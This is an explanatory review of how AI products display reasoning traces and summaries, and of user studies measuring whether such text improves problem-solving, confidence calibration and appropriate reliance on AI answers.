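# Whether longer AI reasoning text helps users, and how fluent explanations affect reliance

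## What reasoning text do users see, and how is its usefulness measured?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. The working can run to many pages, and some AI products let users read part of it, either as the model wrote it or in shortened form. Companies have presented this partly as a way to help users. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), Anthropic's announcement that it would show users the raw working of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, argued that watching the model think makes its answers easier to understand and check.

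Whether that is true depends on people as well as on models. Someone who reads the reasoning might solve the problem better, catch a mistake, or just feel more confident. An experiment that measures only one of these effects can easily miss the others.

### From trace to summary to justification

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. Reasoning models work the same way but receive extra training. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought before responding, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. The models learn to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes. Because the answer comes last, it can draw on the whole chain of thought.

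A model's reasoning is ordinary text. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) uses the example of gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. The model writes a marker that opens an analysis section, then its reasoning, then another marker that opens the final answer. Software outside the model detects the markers and sends the analysis to a separate stream, which an interface can display, hide or replace with something shorter.

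Models often generate a lot of reasoning text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. In the guide's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 generated tokens were reasoning. Customers pay for reasoning tokens even when they don't see them.

The reasoning trace, which many researchers call the chain of thought, is the full intermediate text. A reasoning summary is a shortened version of the trace, usually written by another model, that users see in its place. A post-hoc explanation is a justification the model generates after the answer, without access to how it reached that answer. A user could easily mistake any of these for another. Anthropic's current developer guide, *Thinking*, includes a sample question that can illustrate the difference: what is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and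 462? The answer is 21.

- A reasoning trace might run like this (the example is invented, since Anthropic does not release the real one): "The digits of 1071 add up to 9, so try 9. But 462 / 9 isn't whole. Try 3, which leaves 357 and 154. 7 goes into both, leaving 51 and 22. Nothing else in common, so 3 × 7 = 21. Check by repeated division: remainders 147, 21, 0. Yes, 21."
- The reasoning summary in Anthropic's guide names the Euclidean algorithm (the method of repeated division), lists three divisions and states the result.
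- A post-hoc explanation, also invented, might be: "It is 21 because 1071 = 21 × 51 and 462 = 21 × 22, and 51 and 22 share no factor."

The post-hoc explanation is probably the easiest of these to check, and here it proves the answer, but readers couldn't tell from it that the model had tried 9 first. The trace is closer to a record of the work, though not a fully reliable one. Anthropic warned in 2025 that models very often base their decisions on factors that their traces leave out.

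The same trace can also be shown in different forms. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, call the visible form a "reasoning representation". It might be a running series of steps, a plan followed by its execution, or a chain of subproblems. They argue that users can still be unable to find the error in an accurate trace, so the form itself needs testing with people.

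### What products show in late 2026

Most public documentation covers the companies' APIs, which outside developers use to build on a model. The API determines what text a developer can get, and the developer decides how much of it to show users. The help pages for the companies' own chat apps go into less detail.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all withhold the raw trace from users of their flagship models. As of late November 2026, no setting in Anthropic's API returns it. Developers can request a summary written by a different model from the one answering the question. Otherwise, the newer Claude models return an empty field in place of the summary. Models up to Claude Opus 4.6 returned a summary by default, so within two years Anthropic has gone from raw text to summaries to no reasoning text by default. Its chat app has offered more than the API default. Anthropic's *Using extended thinking*,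 a help page from the Claude 4 generation, describes a "Thinking" indicator with a timer, above an expandable section that holds a summary.

According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the Gemini API similarly returns only the final output unless a developer turns on "thought summaries", and even then a simple request may not involve enough reasoning to generate one. Google bills for the full thoughts whether or not it returns a summary.

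According to OpenAI's API guide from mid-2026, the GPT-5.5 period, developers likewise receive reasoning summaries only if they opt in. In the guide's example, the model names the capital of France in a six-word answer, accompanied by a summary of about 75 words. The summary mentions that the question is simple, that the answer could include a hint of Parisian charm, and that it should avoid fluff. It gives a user trying to verify the answer nothing beyond the answer itself.

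ChatGPT shows users a summary of its reasoning, written by a "summarizer model" that also blocks harmful content, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025). As of May 2026, the app typically put this text in a drop-down that users could open, according to *Explaining Too Much?* by Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026). GPT-6, introduced in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 7 October 2026, can start answering while it continues to think and add further findings as they arrive, so users may now read part of an answer before the reasoning behind the rest exists. Users can also choose how much thinking they want. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists a slider with levels from Instant to Extra High, plus a separate Pro option.

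Anyone who runs an open-weight model, by contrast, can read everything it generates. Several companies that publish these models also return the reasoning trace through their own APIs. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes a separate field for the trace beside the answer, with reasoning on by default for the V4 models. Moonshot AI's *Thinking Models* describes the same kind of field for Kimi K3, which always reasons. Mistral's recent small and medium models include a full "thinking chunk" before the answer when a developer sets reasoning effort to high. Traces can be short and ordinary. In DeepSeek's sample, a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou, and the model writes in its trace that it needs to get today's date and then call a weather function.

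Users may not see the trace even when developers have access to it. OpenAI gives gpt-oss developers the raw trace for analysis and safety research, but tells them not to show it to end users and recommends showing a summary instead.

To compare the main ways of displaying reasoning, Fernandes and colleagues gave 559 people an AI chat and ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the US law school admission test. One group saw only the AI's answers. Another saw a full trace, followed by a button that revealed the answer, and a third group saw a summary with the answer. The researchers left out the drop-down, which users must open to read the reasoning, because it would have added another factor to the design. The results may therefore apply less well to ChatGPT, where many users may never open the text.

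### Performance, trust, reliance and calibration

Task performance is how well a person does on the task with the AI's help, measured in this experiment as the number of problems correct out of ten. It is the most obvious thing to measure, but on its own it can make blind acceptance look like a benefit. Suppose an AI gets nine questions in ten right and a user working alone would get six. If some feature of the text leads the user to accept every answer, the score rises to nine, even though the user has become no better at noticing the wrong answer.

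Self-reported trust is how much people say they trust a system, usually in a questionnaire. Fernandes and colleagues measured it on a five-point scale after participants finished all ten problems. People can say they trust a system and still check its answers, or express doubts and still copy them.

Reliance means that users act on or accept the AI's answer, and overreliance means that they accept a wrong one. A study can detect overreliance only if its AI makes mistakes, and Fernandes and colleagues deliberately included problems that their AI got wrong. On its own, the AI scored five out of ten.

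Two rates describe reliance more fully than a single total:

- acceptance of right answers, the share of the AI's right answers that the person accepts;
- acceptance of wrong answers, the share of its wrong answers that the person accepts.

The acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong answers measures discrimination, or how well users distinguish the two. Suppose the AI gets six questions right and four wrong. A user who accepts everything has rates of 100% and 100%, a difference of zero. A sceptic who accepts three right answers and two wrong ones has rates of 50% and 50%, also a difference of zero. A careful checker who accepts five right answers and one wrong one has rates of 83% and 25%, a difference of 58 percentage points. The sceptic and the checker accept almost the same number of answers (five and six), but only the checker distinguishes right answers from wrong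 ones. Reducing reliance across the board is therefore a poor goal, because it cuts overreliance but also makes people reject answers that would have helped them.

Acceptance rates can overstate the AI's influence because they include people who would have reached the same answer alone. To avoid this, some experimenters record each person's answer before showing the AI's, then count how often people switch.

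Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Studies normally ask about confidence in the person's own final answer, but they can also ask about the AI's. Fernandes and colleagues asked everyone to rate their confidence in their own answer on a slider after each problem, and those who saw reasoning text also rated their confidence in the AI's answer. At the end, participants estimated how many of the ten problems they had solved correctly. Subtracting the true score from that estimate gives a simple measure of overestimation.

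Lim and colleagues recorded which reasoning formats participants preferred. They separately tested whether participants could find a planted error and whether their trust matched the evidence they were shown.

### Scoring confidence

Let $c_i$ be a person's confidence in their answer to question $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Over $n$ questions, Fernandes and colleagues compute three quantities that matter here:

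$$\text{calibration bias} = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

$$\text{confidence gap} = \text{mean confidence when right} - \text{mean confidence when wrong}$$

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A positive bias means overconfidence. The confidence gap measures discrimination, as the difference in acceptance rates does, but it uses confidence instead of acceptance. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and lower scores are better.

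For example, two hypothetical users, Ana and Ben, each get six of ten questions right. Ana always states 80% confidence. Ben states 90% when he is right and 50% when he is wrong. Ana's bias is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. Ben's mean confidence is (6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.74, so his bias is 0.14. Ana's confidence is off by 0.2 on each right answer and 0.8 on each wrong one, so her Brier score, the mean squared error, is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28. Ben's is off by 0.1 and 0.5, so his score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.106.

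| Stated confidence (6 of 10 right) | Bias | Gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: always 80% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Ben: 90% when right, 50% when wrong | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.106 |
| Always 50% | −0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 40% when right, 90% when wrong | 0 | −0.50 | 0.54 |

Someone who always says 50% is off by a half every time, so they score 0.25 however many questions they get right. Ana's score is worse than this benchmark, so her confidence ratings are worse than no information.

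If Ana lowered her constant rating to 60%, her bias would disappear, but her Brier score would only fall to 0.24. Most of Ben's advantage comes from knowing which of his answers are likely to be wrong. A person can even have zero bias while being most confident in their wrong answers, as in the table's last row, because overconfidence on some answers cancels out underconfidence on others. Low bias is therefore weak evidence that reasoning text has helped someone judge their own work, unless the confidence gap or the Brier score also improves.

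The gap cannot be calculated for a person who gets everything right, so Fernandes and colleagues had to drop one participant from that analysis. The gap also depends on how widely people spread their ratings, so the researchers report a rank-based measure as well. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Ana would score 0.5, the same as guessing, and Ben would score 1, even if his ratings were 51% and 50%.

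## Do people solve problems better with the full reasoning, a summary or neither?

In the 559-person trial by Fernandes and colleagues, people who saw a summary of the AI's reasoning solved about as many problems as people who saw only the answer, and people who saw the full reasoning solved fewer. The full reasoning may not have caused the lower scores, because that group also used a different model and had to press a button to see the answer. There is also evidence that reasoning text helps, most notably from radiologists, who diagnosed more cases correctly with step-by-step explanations than with little more than the AI's verdict.

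### Results of the 559-person trial

The researchers recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Each person worked through the ten problems in random order, with the problem on the left of the screen and an AI chat on the right. They had to send the AI at least one message per problem, with no upper limit. The researchers registered two predictions in advance: both kinds of reasoning text would raise scores, and summaries would produce the most accurate self-assessments.

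| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Model | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-5 |
| Problems right, out of ten | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Own estimate of problems right | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Calibration bias | 0.189 | 0.265 | 0.222 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.342 | 0.296 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Average time, in minutes | 43 | 51 | 59 |

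The full-trace group solved 0.72 fewer problems than the answer-only group. The data are reasonably compatible with a difference of about 0.4 to 1.0 problems (the 95% confidence interval), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result.

All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems. They had a reason to estimate carefully, because the researchers had promised a £0.40 bonus to anyone whose estimate matched their score (in the end everyone got it). Yet the correlation between estimates and scores was only 0.07 to 0.10 in each group, too low to distinguish from zero.

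The confidence ratings for individual problems were also poor. Every group's average Brier score was worse than the 0.25 that constant 50% ratings would earn, mainly because people were overconfident. Someone who gets 62% of problems right and always states 81% confidence, roughly the averages in the answer-only group, would score about 0.27. People were still slightly more confident when they were right, by 4.7 to 6.5 percentage points, with no detectable difference between the groups.

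The full-trace group had the largest calibration bias, but it wasn't noticeably more confident than the others. Average confidence was 81% with either the full trace or the answer only and 83% with a summary, and these differences were not statistically significant. Fernandes and colleagues write that exposure to traces inflated people's confidence in their own performance. At least for full traces, a simpler description fits their data. People scored lower but didn't lower their confidence to match, so whatever reduced their scores also accounts for most of their extra overconfidence.

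The self-estimates warrant some caution because they changed between versions of the analysis. In a workshop paper by Fernandes and colleagues, which covered 569 participants, the full-trace group overestimated its score by 3.16 problems, compared with 2.44 in the final paper. The standard deviation in the workshop paper was 6.31, which is implausibly large for a ten-problem test and suggests that a few people gave impossible estimates. The researchers later excluded six people for errors such as claiming more right answers than there were problems. Participants' actual scores barely changed between the two versions.

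Both kinds of reasoning text raised trust by about 0.2 points on the five-point scale, so the lowest-scoring group trusted its AI more than the highest-scoring group did. People who saw reasoning text also found the chat more interesting and exciting, which the researchers link to overestimation. Average ratings of overall workload were similar in all three groups, between 44 and 46 out of 100.

### Did summaries really make no difference?

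The comparison between summaries and answers alone is the least confounded in the trial, because both groups used GPT-5 and neither had to press a button to see the answer. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that summaries "preserved" performance because the difference of 0.07 problems was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). But a non-significant difference can also mean that a study was too small to detect a real one.

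The published means and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 problems out of ten for the answer-only group's advantage. Summaries might therefore have raised scores by as much as 0.2 problems or lowered them by as much as 0.4. "Preserved" is a fair description if half a problem is the smallest difference worth caring about, but the question is still open if a quarter of a problem matters. The researchers had predicted that summaries would improve scores, but any improvement was probably small.

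The summary group's trust rating was 0.22 points higher, with an interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.37. The trial's most secure finding about reasoning text is probably that, with the same model, adding a summary made people trust the AI slightly more, with no sign that they solved more problems.

Even this comparison is flawed, because after each problem the summary group answered extra questions about the AI's reasoning and answer that the answer-only group didn't get. These questions may have made people think about the reasoning more than they would outside the trial, in which case the trial would overstate any benefit of summaries. The summary group also took 16 minutes longer on average than the answer-only group, and it's unclear how much of that time they spent reading and how much they spent answering the extra questions.

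### Why did the full-trace group do worse?

The full-trace group may have scored lower because long traces distract or mislead people. It also differed from the other groups in two other ways, and either could have lowered its scores.

The first is the model. OpenAI withholds GPT-5's raw traces, so the researchers used gpt-oss-20b for this group. To make the comparison fair, they chose problems on which both models scored five out of ten. But participants could also ask about a particular option, challenge the answer or request a simpler explanation, and GPT-5 may have handled those messages better. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that the models may also differ in style, fluency and the kinds of mistakes they make.

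The button's effect is harder to assess. People in the full-trace group could press it to see the AI's answer or carry on without seeing it. The researchers wanted them to form their own view first, which they argue should have encouraged careful thinking. If it did, full traces do more harm than the study measured. But the button could also have done harm, because anyone who didn't press it had to work out the AI's answer from the trace and might have misread it or not bothered.

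Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two difficult law-school problems and two tasks estimating how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. Most groups saw an answer with an explanation. One group saw an explanation without the answer and had to infer it or, for the jars, do the last step of the calculation.

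Leaving out the answer made people use the advice less, whether it was good or bad. In the jar task, people given the ordinary advice moved towards it 91% of the time when it was better than their own guess. When people had to finish the calculation themselves, this fell to 67%. For bad advice, the rate fell from 85% to 57%. On the law-school problems, leaving out the answer had no detectable effect on accuracy. But each group gave only about 200 answers to those problems, so the experiment could easily have missed a drop as large as the full-trace group's seven percentage points.

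So the button is a plausible but unproven cause of the lower scores. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to show one group a model's full trace and another group a summary of that trace, and present the answer identically to both. Fernandes and colleagues suggest similar follow-up experiments. For now, their result is best read as a warning about one way of showing full traces, with one open-weight model.

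The full-trace group averaged 5.46, with an interval of about 5.3 to 5.6. The model alone scored 5.00, as would anyone who copied all its answers. The difference was highly significant, so on balance people who read full traces corrected some of the AI's mistakes, though fewer than the other groups did. The paper's discussion section also understates this result by putting the group's performance at the level of the model alone, which supports the researchers' view that people followed the AI instead of thinking with it.

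### Does the AI's help raise scores at all?

Everyone in the trial had an AI, so it doesn't show how they would have done alone. An earlier study by much of the same team compared people with and without AI on 20 law-school problems. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) reported it in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, later published in a journal as "AI makes you smarter but none the wiser". In the first experiment, 246 people using GPT-4o averaged 12.98 right answers, compared with 9.45 in an older sample of 3,543 people who had worked unaided. In the second, the researchers recruited their own comparison group, and the 245 people with AI averaged 13.31, compared with 9.71 for the 207 without it.

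The table puts these results on the same scale as the later experiments. For the 2024 paper it uses the second experiment.

| Law-school problems | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues, 2024 | 49% | 68% | 67% |
| Bo and colleagues | 36% | 50% | 46% |
| Fernandes and colleagues, 2026, answer only | not measured | 50% | 62% |
| The same trial, summary | not measured | 50% | 61% |
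| The same trial, full trace | not measured | 50% | 55% |

In the 2024 study, AI help improved people's results by about 18 percentage points, far more than any difference found in 2026 between ways of showing the reasoning. But people with AI did slightly worse than they would have by copying all its answers. Many did more or less copy them. In the first experiment, 145 of the 246 participants described relying heavily on the chatbot, for example by pasting in the question and accepting the reply.

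The 2026 participants beat their AI by a clear margin, probably because the researchers chose problems that gave them more AI mistakes to catch. That choice also explains the AI's unusually low score. A current model would get far more than half of ordinary law-school problems right.

The results support the "none the wiser" part of the title, but they don't establish that AI makes people overestimate themselves more. In the second 2024 experiment, people overestimated their scores by 3.8 problems out of 20 with AI and by 3.9 without it. The first experiment did suggest that AI made the bias worse, but it relied on the older sample, whose members had taken part in a different study. People tend to overestimate how well they have done on these problems even without AI, so much of the overestimation in the 2026 trial may have nothing to do with AI. Neither a summary nor a full trace corrected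 it in that trial.

Bo and colleagues tested how people use advice that comes with an explanation. They made half of the advice wrong on purpose, with GPT-4o arguing for a wrong option. Participants got 36.0% of answers right alone and 46.1% after reading the advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice. They fell 16 points short because they followed bad advice or ignored good advice.

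Among people whose first answer differed from the advice, those given the ordinary explained version adopted it 66% of the time when it was right and 56% of the time when it was wrong, so the explanations did little to help them distinguish good advice from bad. People given a one-sentence reminder to verify the information were more selective, adopting 71% of the right advice and 44% of the wrong advice. The reminder didn't have the same effect in the jar task, and it didn't significantly raise accuracy in either task.

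People's confidence did not indicate whether they had made the right choice about the advice. On the law-school problems, it rose more after wrong choices than after right ones.

That experiment shows that people can accept a wrong answer even when it comes with an explanation. Because every group saw an explanation, the experiment doesn't show whether having one is better than having none.

### Experiments in which explanations helped

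The best evidence in favour of reasoning text comes from professionals. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz. Each case had a short description and at least one scan, and the radiologists typed in their own diagnosis instead of picking from a list. They had an average of almost 14 years' medical experience. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups:

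- no AI help;
- a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, averaging 63 words;
- a list of GPT-4's five most likely diagnoses with a brief justification for each, averaging 209 words;
- a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis, averaging 189 words.

Radiologists who read the step-by-step explanations did best. They were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the group without AI and 7.2 points more often than the group given a diagnosis with almost no explanation. The second comparison is more relevant here because both groups had AI help and differed mainly in the explanation, but it is also less certain, with an interval of 0.3 to 14.2 points. The list of five diagnoses was the longest text but did not significantly improve on having no AI, so any benefit of the step-by-step format didn't come from length alone.

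The explanations may account for less than the full 7.2 points. The groups were small, with 23 radiologists in the step-by-step group and 24 in the near-bare one. After adjusting for experience and other background differences, the researchers reported that the advantage over the near-bare diagnosis was no longer significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.081).

GPT-4 also made better diagnoses when it reasoned step by step, getting 80% of cases right compared with 75% when it gave the diagnosis directly. That difference could account for as much as 5 of the 7.2 points even if the radiologists had ignored the explanations.

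Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways and got different results. The step-by-step format still did better in a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format, the step-by-step format's advantage over the nearly bare diagnosis shrank to about four percentage points (94.0% against 89.6%) and was not significant. They point out that the second check excludes the cases where AI help mattered most. It also excludes much of the data, so it can't rule out a real effect.

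The figures only partly support the researchers' suggestion that step-by-step explanations help doctors spot the AI's errors. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists with step-by-step explanations followed it 30% of the time. Those given a diagnosis with very little explanation followed it between 25% and 31% of the time, depending on whether that explanation was correct. Step-by-step explanations did clearly better only than a list of five diagnoses, where radiologists followed a wrong first choice at least 63% of the time. The gain over the diagnosis with very little explanation seems to have come mainly from radiologists accepting right diagnoses more often. They accepted a right diagnosis about as often when the step-by-step explanation contained errors (94%) as when it didn't (91%), which one wouldn't expect if they were checking each step.

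A much smaller study, *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), found a bigger effect. Its 20 volunteers used a diagram of who trusted whom in an online community to predict how much one member trusted another. Each answered 12 questions twice, once with an AI explanation and once without. The explanations raised accuracy by 29% and confidence by 25%.

The study compared some AI help with none, so it doesn't show that an explanation is better than a plain answer. The researchers hid the AI's final answer to encourage careful reading, but an explanation that stops just short of its conclusion can still give the answer away. Volunteers also saw each question twice, which may have helped those who saw the version without an explanation first. They had no background in this kind of problem, so they may have learned how to approach it from the explanations. That would be a real benefit that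 an experiment with familiar-looking logic problems could miss.

### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because the studies use different baselines. Explanations look most useful when compared with no AI, as in the volunteers' task and the radiologists' 12-point gain. Compared with an AI answer alone, the estimated gain is 7 points for radiologists, not adjusted for GPT-4's better diagnoses, and roughly zero for people who read summaries of GPT-5's reasoning.

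The radiology experiment also used a different kind of text. GPT-4's step-by-step explanations were short and organised around a single diagnosis, which makes them more like the summaries in the 2026 trial than the raw output of gpt-oss-20b. The experiment therefore has little bearing on whether full traces are harmful.

Expertise is the most appealing explanation for the remaining gap, though there was no clear sign in the radiology experiment that more expertise brought more benefit. A radiologist can check each step against the scan and years of experience, whereas someone new to law-school problems has to check an argument using the same skills the problem is testing. In the radiology experiment, for specialists working on cases in their own field, the step-by-step explanations added about 13 points over no AI and the near-bare diagnosis added about 8. That 5-point difference is no larger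 than the one for the whole group. These subgroups are too small to settle the matter, and an experiment that gave the same explanations to experts and novices would be a better test.

The AI's accuracy probably matters at least as much. Suppose that people working alone are right half the time, and that an explanation leads them to accept an extra 10% of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. For each of those answers, they replace a 50% chance of being right with the AI's success rate. If the AI is right 80% of the time, as GPT-4 was with the step-by-step format, their score rises by 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.50), or 3 percentage points. If it is right half the time, as in the 2026 trial, their score doesn't change, so the same text would seem to help in the first experiment but not in the second.

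The radiologists accepted more right diagnoses without clearly accepting more wrong ones, so a greater willingness to accept answers probably doesn't fully explain their results. But GPT-4 was wrong on only four of the step-by-step cases, too few to be sure. If that willingness explains much of the effect, reasoning text will seem increasingly useful as models improve, even though people may be no better at catching the remaining mistakes.

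## Do people read long reasoning text or skim it?

Most users probably skim long reasoning traces or read selected parts, but no published study appears to have tracked people's eye movements as they read a trace or counted how often users open one. The most direct evidence comes from people reading ordinary AI answers, and the evidence on traces is mostly self-reported.

### Where people look in an AI answer

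Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tracked 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. The workers chose Wikipedia topics they wanted to know more about and asked a chatbot at least three questions about each. Software logged the mouse's position and used the worker's webcam to estimate which character of text they were looking at, both about ten times a second.

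On average, people gave more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest. They reached the end of short answers quickly and reread the text. With longer answers, they spent more of their time near the start and progressed more slowly.

Readers' slower progress through long answers doesn't mean they read them more carefully. Chang and colleagues plotted the fraction of the answer read against the fraction of the session elapsed, so someone reading at a constant speed would also seem to progress more slowly through a longer text.

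Some people read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and returned to earlier text, and some "barely read the response at all".

The study probably understates skimming. Participants had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation, rate the answers and write a summary afterwards. Of the 83 original workers, 39 fell below a threshold for time spent looking at the answers or for the share of characters viewed, and the researchers dropped 24 after checking their summaries. Poor webcams may explain some of these cases, but this screening makes the remaining readers look more thorough.

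For medium and long answers, mouse movements closely matched eye movements because people had to scroll. Companies could therefore estimate reasonably well how far users read into a long trace by tracking the mouse, without using cameras. An earlier dataset, *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), was collected with specialised eye-tracking equipment in a laboratory, but it too covers answers rather than traces.

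### Seeing text and taking it in

People can look at a sentence without taking it in. *TraceMind* (Mei, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested what people had absorbed from text they wrote with an AI. In the study, 62 people aged 18 to 30 used GPT-5.4 to help them draft an announcement or a post seeking a roommate. The researchers then split each final draft into single pieces of information and tested the writer on them with multiple-choice questions, which produced 1,187 results.

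Their system used mouse and keyboard records to predict what each writer had taken in. Given one item a writer recognised and one they didn't, it ranked the recognised item higher 81% of the time. The most informative signals were returning to a passage, revising it and checking it against the chat. Isolated signals were less informative, so time on screen alone would probably be a poor measure of how much of a reasoning trace someone had absorbed.

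Users rarely do any of these things with a trace, because they have no draft to revise and most will never use the text again. If revising and checking help people absorb information, people may take in less from a trace than from a draft of the same length. But the study can't establish that revising and checking help, because people may do more of both with passages they already care about.

Scroll data is cruder. *The first-ever UX Study of Google's AI Overviews*, published in 2025 by Growth Memo, a sponsored newsletter about search marketing, covered the AI summaries above Google's search results. Seventy people in the United States each did eight searches while thinking aloud, and analysts coded about 400 encounters with an Overview. Among people who looked at one for at least five seconds, the median reader scrolled through 30% of its height.

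The analysts judged that 86% of participants skimmed quickly, even though 88% clicked "show more" to expand a shortened Overview. Opening a text is therefore weak evidence of reading it, and this would also apply to any figures a company published on how often users open its reasoning drop-down.

The scroll figures are not very reliable. Growth Memo reports a median depth of 30% and an average of 75%, but if half the readers scrolled no further than 30%, the average could be at most 65%, even if everyone else reached the bottom. The 75% also conflicts with its averages by topic, which range from 34% to 54%. A depth of 0% means only that someone never scrolled, and they may have read everything already visible. The study is rough evidence that many people stop early, but the exact figure of 30% deserves little weight.

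### Do people read the traces themselves?

People may read a smaller share of a trace than of an answer, partly because they asked for the answer and partly because traces can be very long. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small reasoning model that averaged more than 15,000 tokens on maths questions. Assuming four tokens for every three words and 240 words a minute, a 15,000-token trace would take about 47 minutes to read.

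Boris Cherny, who works on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, wrote on Hacker News in April 2026 (as bcherny) that a setting hid the model's thinking "since most people don't look at it". He gave no numbers, but his remark is the nearest thing to a usage figure. A lack of readers wasn't the only reason to hide the text, because doing so also made the tool faster by removing the wait for summaries.

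Some users replied that they did read the reasoning. One sometimes stopped the model when its reasoning went in the wrong direction, but mostly used the text afterwards to work out what had gone wrong. Another often noticed while reading that they had left something out of their instructions. These replies don't contradict Cherny, since the people who complain about hidden reasoning are probably the ones who read it most.

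Even people who agree to inspect reasoning traces for researchers tend to read selectively. In a preliminary study for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a paper on finding errors in traces, some participants focused on the model's initial plan and others on key assumptions or results. One looked for errors where the model repeated itself. Many found the traces too long and repetitive, and several lost track of the argument when the model corrected itself or changed direction. In a pilot by Felder and colleagues, all four experts started with summaries and opened only the details they wanted.

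*Interactive Reasoning* (2025) tested a display that lets users edit a model's reasoning. One participant read much of the text but said it "might not be practical to do so in every case", and others saw no need to see the steps. Most participants said they would want to double-check the reasoning if they were seeking advice for themselves. Ordinary users, who haven't been asked to study the reasoning, probably read less than the participants in these studies.

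### Did people skim in the 559-person trial?

Fernandes and colleagues write that people skim long reasoning traces. They base this on participants' written comments about how they had used the chatbot and what they thought of its reasoning. The researchers sorted the comments into patterns.

| Main pattern of use | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Took the AI's answers | 35.3% | 27.5% |
| Used the reasoning as a guide | 31.1% | 39.2% |
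| Compared it with their own reasoning | 20.8% | 28.6% |
| Found the trace a burden | 10.4% | no such group |
| Other or unclear | about 2% | 4.7% |

Only the "burden" group, which has 19 people, gives direct evidence about skimming. One said there wasn't time to read such "incredibly long" responses properly, and another asked the model for a shorter version. The other patterns describe what people did with the AI, not how much they read. Someone who took the AI's answer may have read the whole trace and found it convincing, and someone who compared that answer with their own reasoning may have looked only at the conclusion.

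After each problem, participants also rated how useful the reasoning was, and full traces averaged 79 out of 100. This makes it unlikely that most people ignored the traces, though people can give a high rating to text they have barely read.

Fernandes and colleagues suggest that full traces may encourage people to hand over more of the work to the AI, because a larger share of the full-trace group mainly took the AI's answers. The difference is 7.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly −2 to +17), so it could easily be due to chance.

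The average session times (43 minutes with answers only, 51 with full traces and 59 with summaries) are more suggestive. The full-trace group finished eight minutes sooner than the summary group, though both answered the same extra questions. If everyone had read everything, the full-trace group would probably have taken longest.

The full-trace group also took only eight minutes longer than the answer-only group, or 48 seconds per problem. At 240 words a minute, they could read about 190 words in that time, before subtracting any time spent on the extra questions. But this calculation assumes that both groups waited equally long for the AI. The full-trace group used a different model, which may have been faster, and the trace appeared on screen as the model generated it, so people could read during time that the answer-only group spent waiting.

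Skimming is therefore a plausible explanation for the trial's results, but the researchers didn't measure it. Scroll records, or questions about what the trace contained, would have tested this better.

### When is an explanation worth checking?

People may skim reasoning text because reading it closely doesn't seem worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they stand to gain. They can solve the problem themselves, verify the AI's answer or just accept it. Accepting takes almost no effort, so an explanation will reduce overreliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

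A simplified version of the idea fits in one line. Let $e$ be the chance that the AI is wrong, $r$ the chance that checking turns a wrong answer into a right one, $V$ the value of a right answer and $C$ the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when

$$e \times r \times V > C$$

Suppose the AI is wrong one time in five and checking fixes every mistake. If a right answer pays 50 cents, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If it pays 1 cent, checking is worth up to a fifth of a cent, and most people would sensibly accept the AI's answer without checking it.

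Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%. Some people also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

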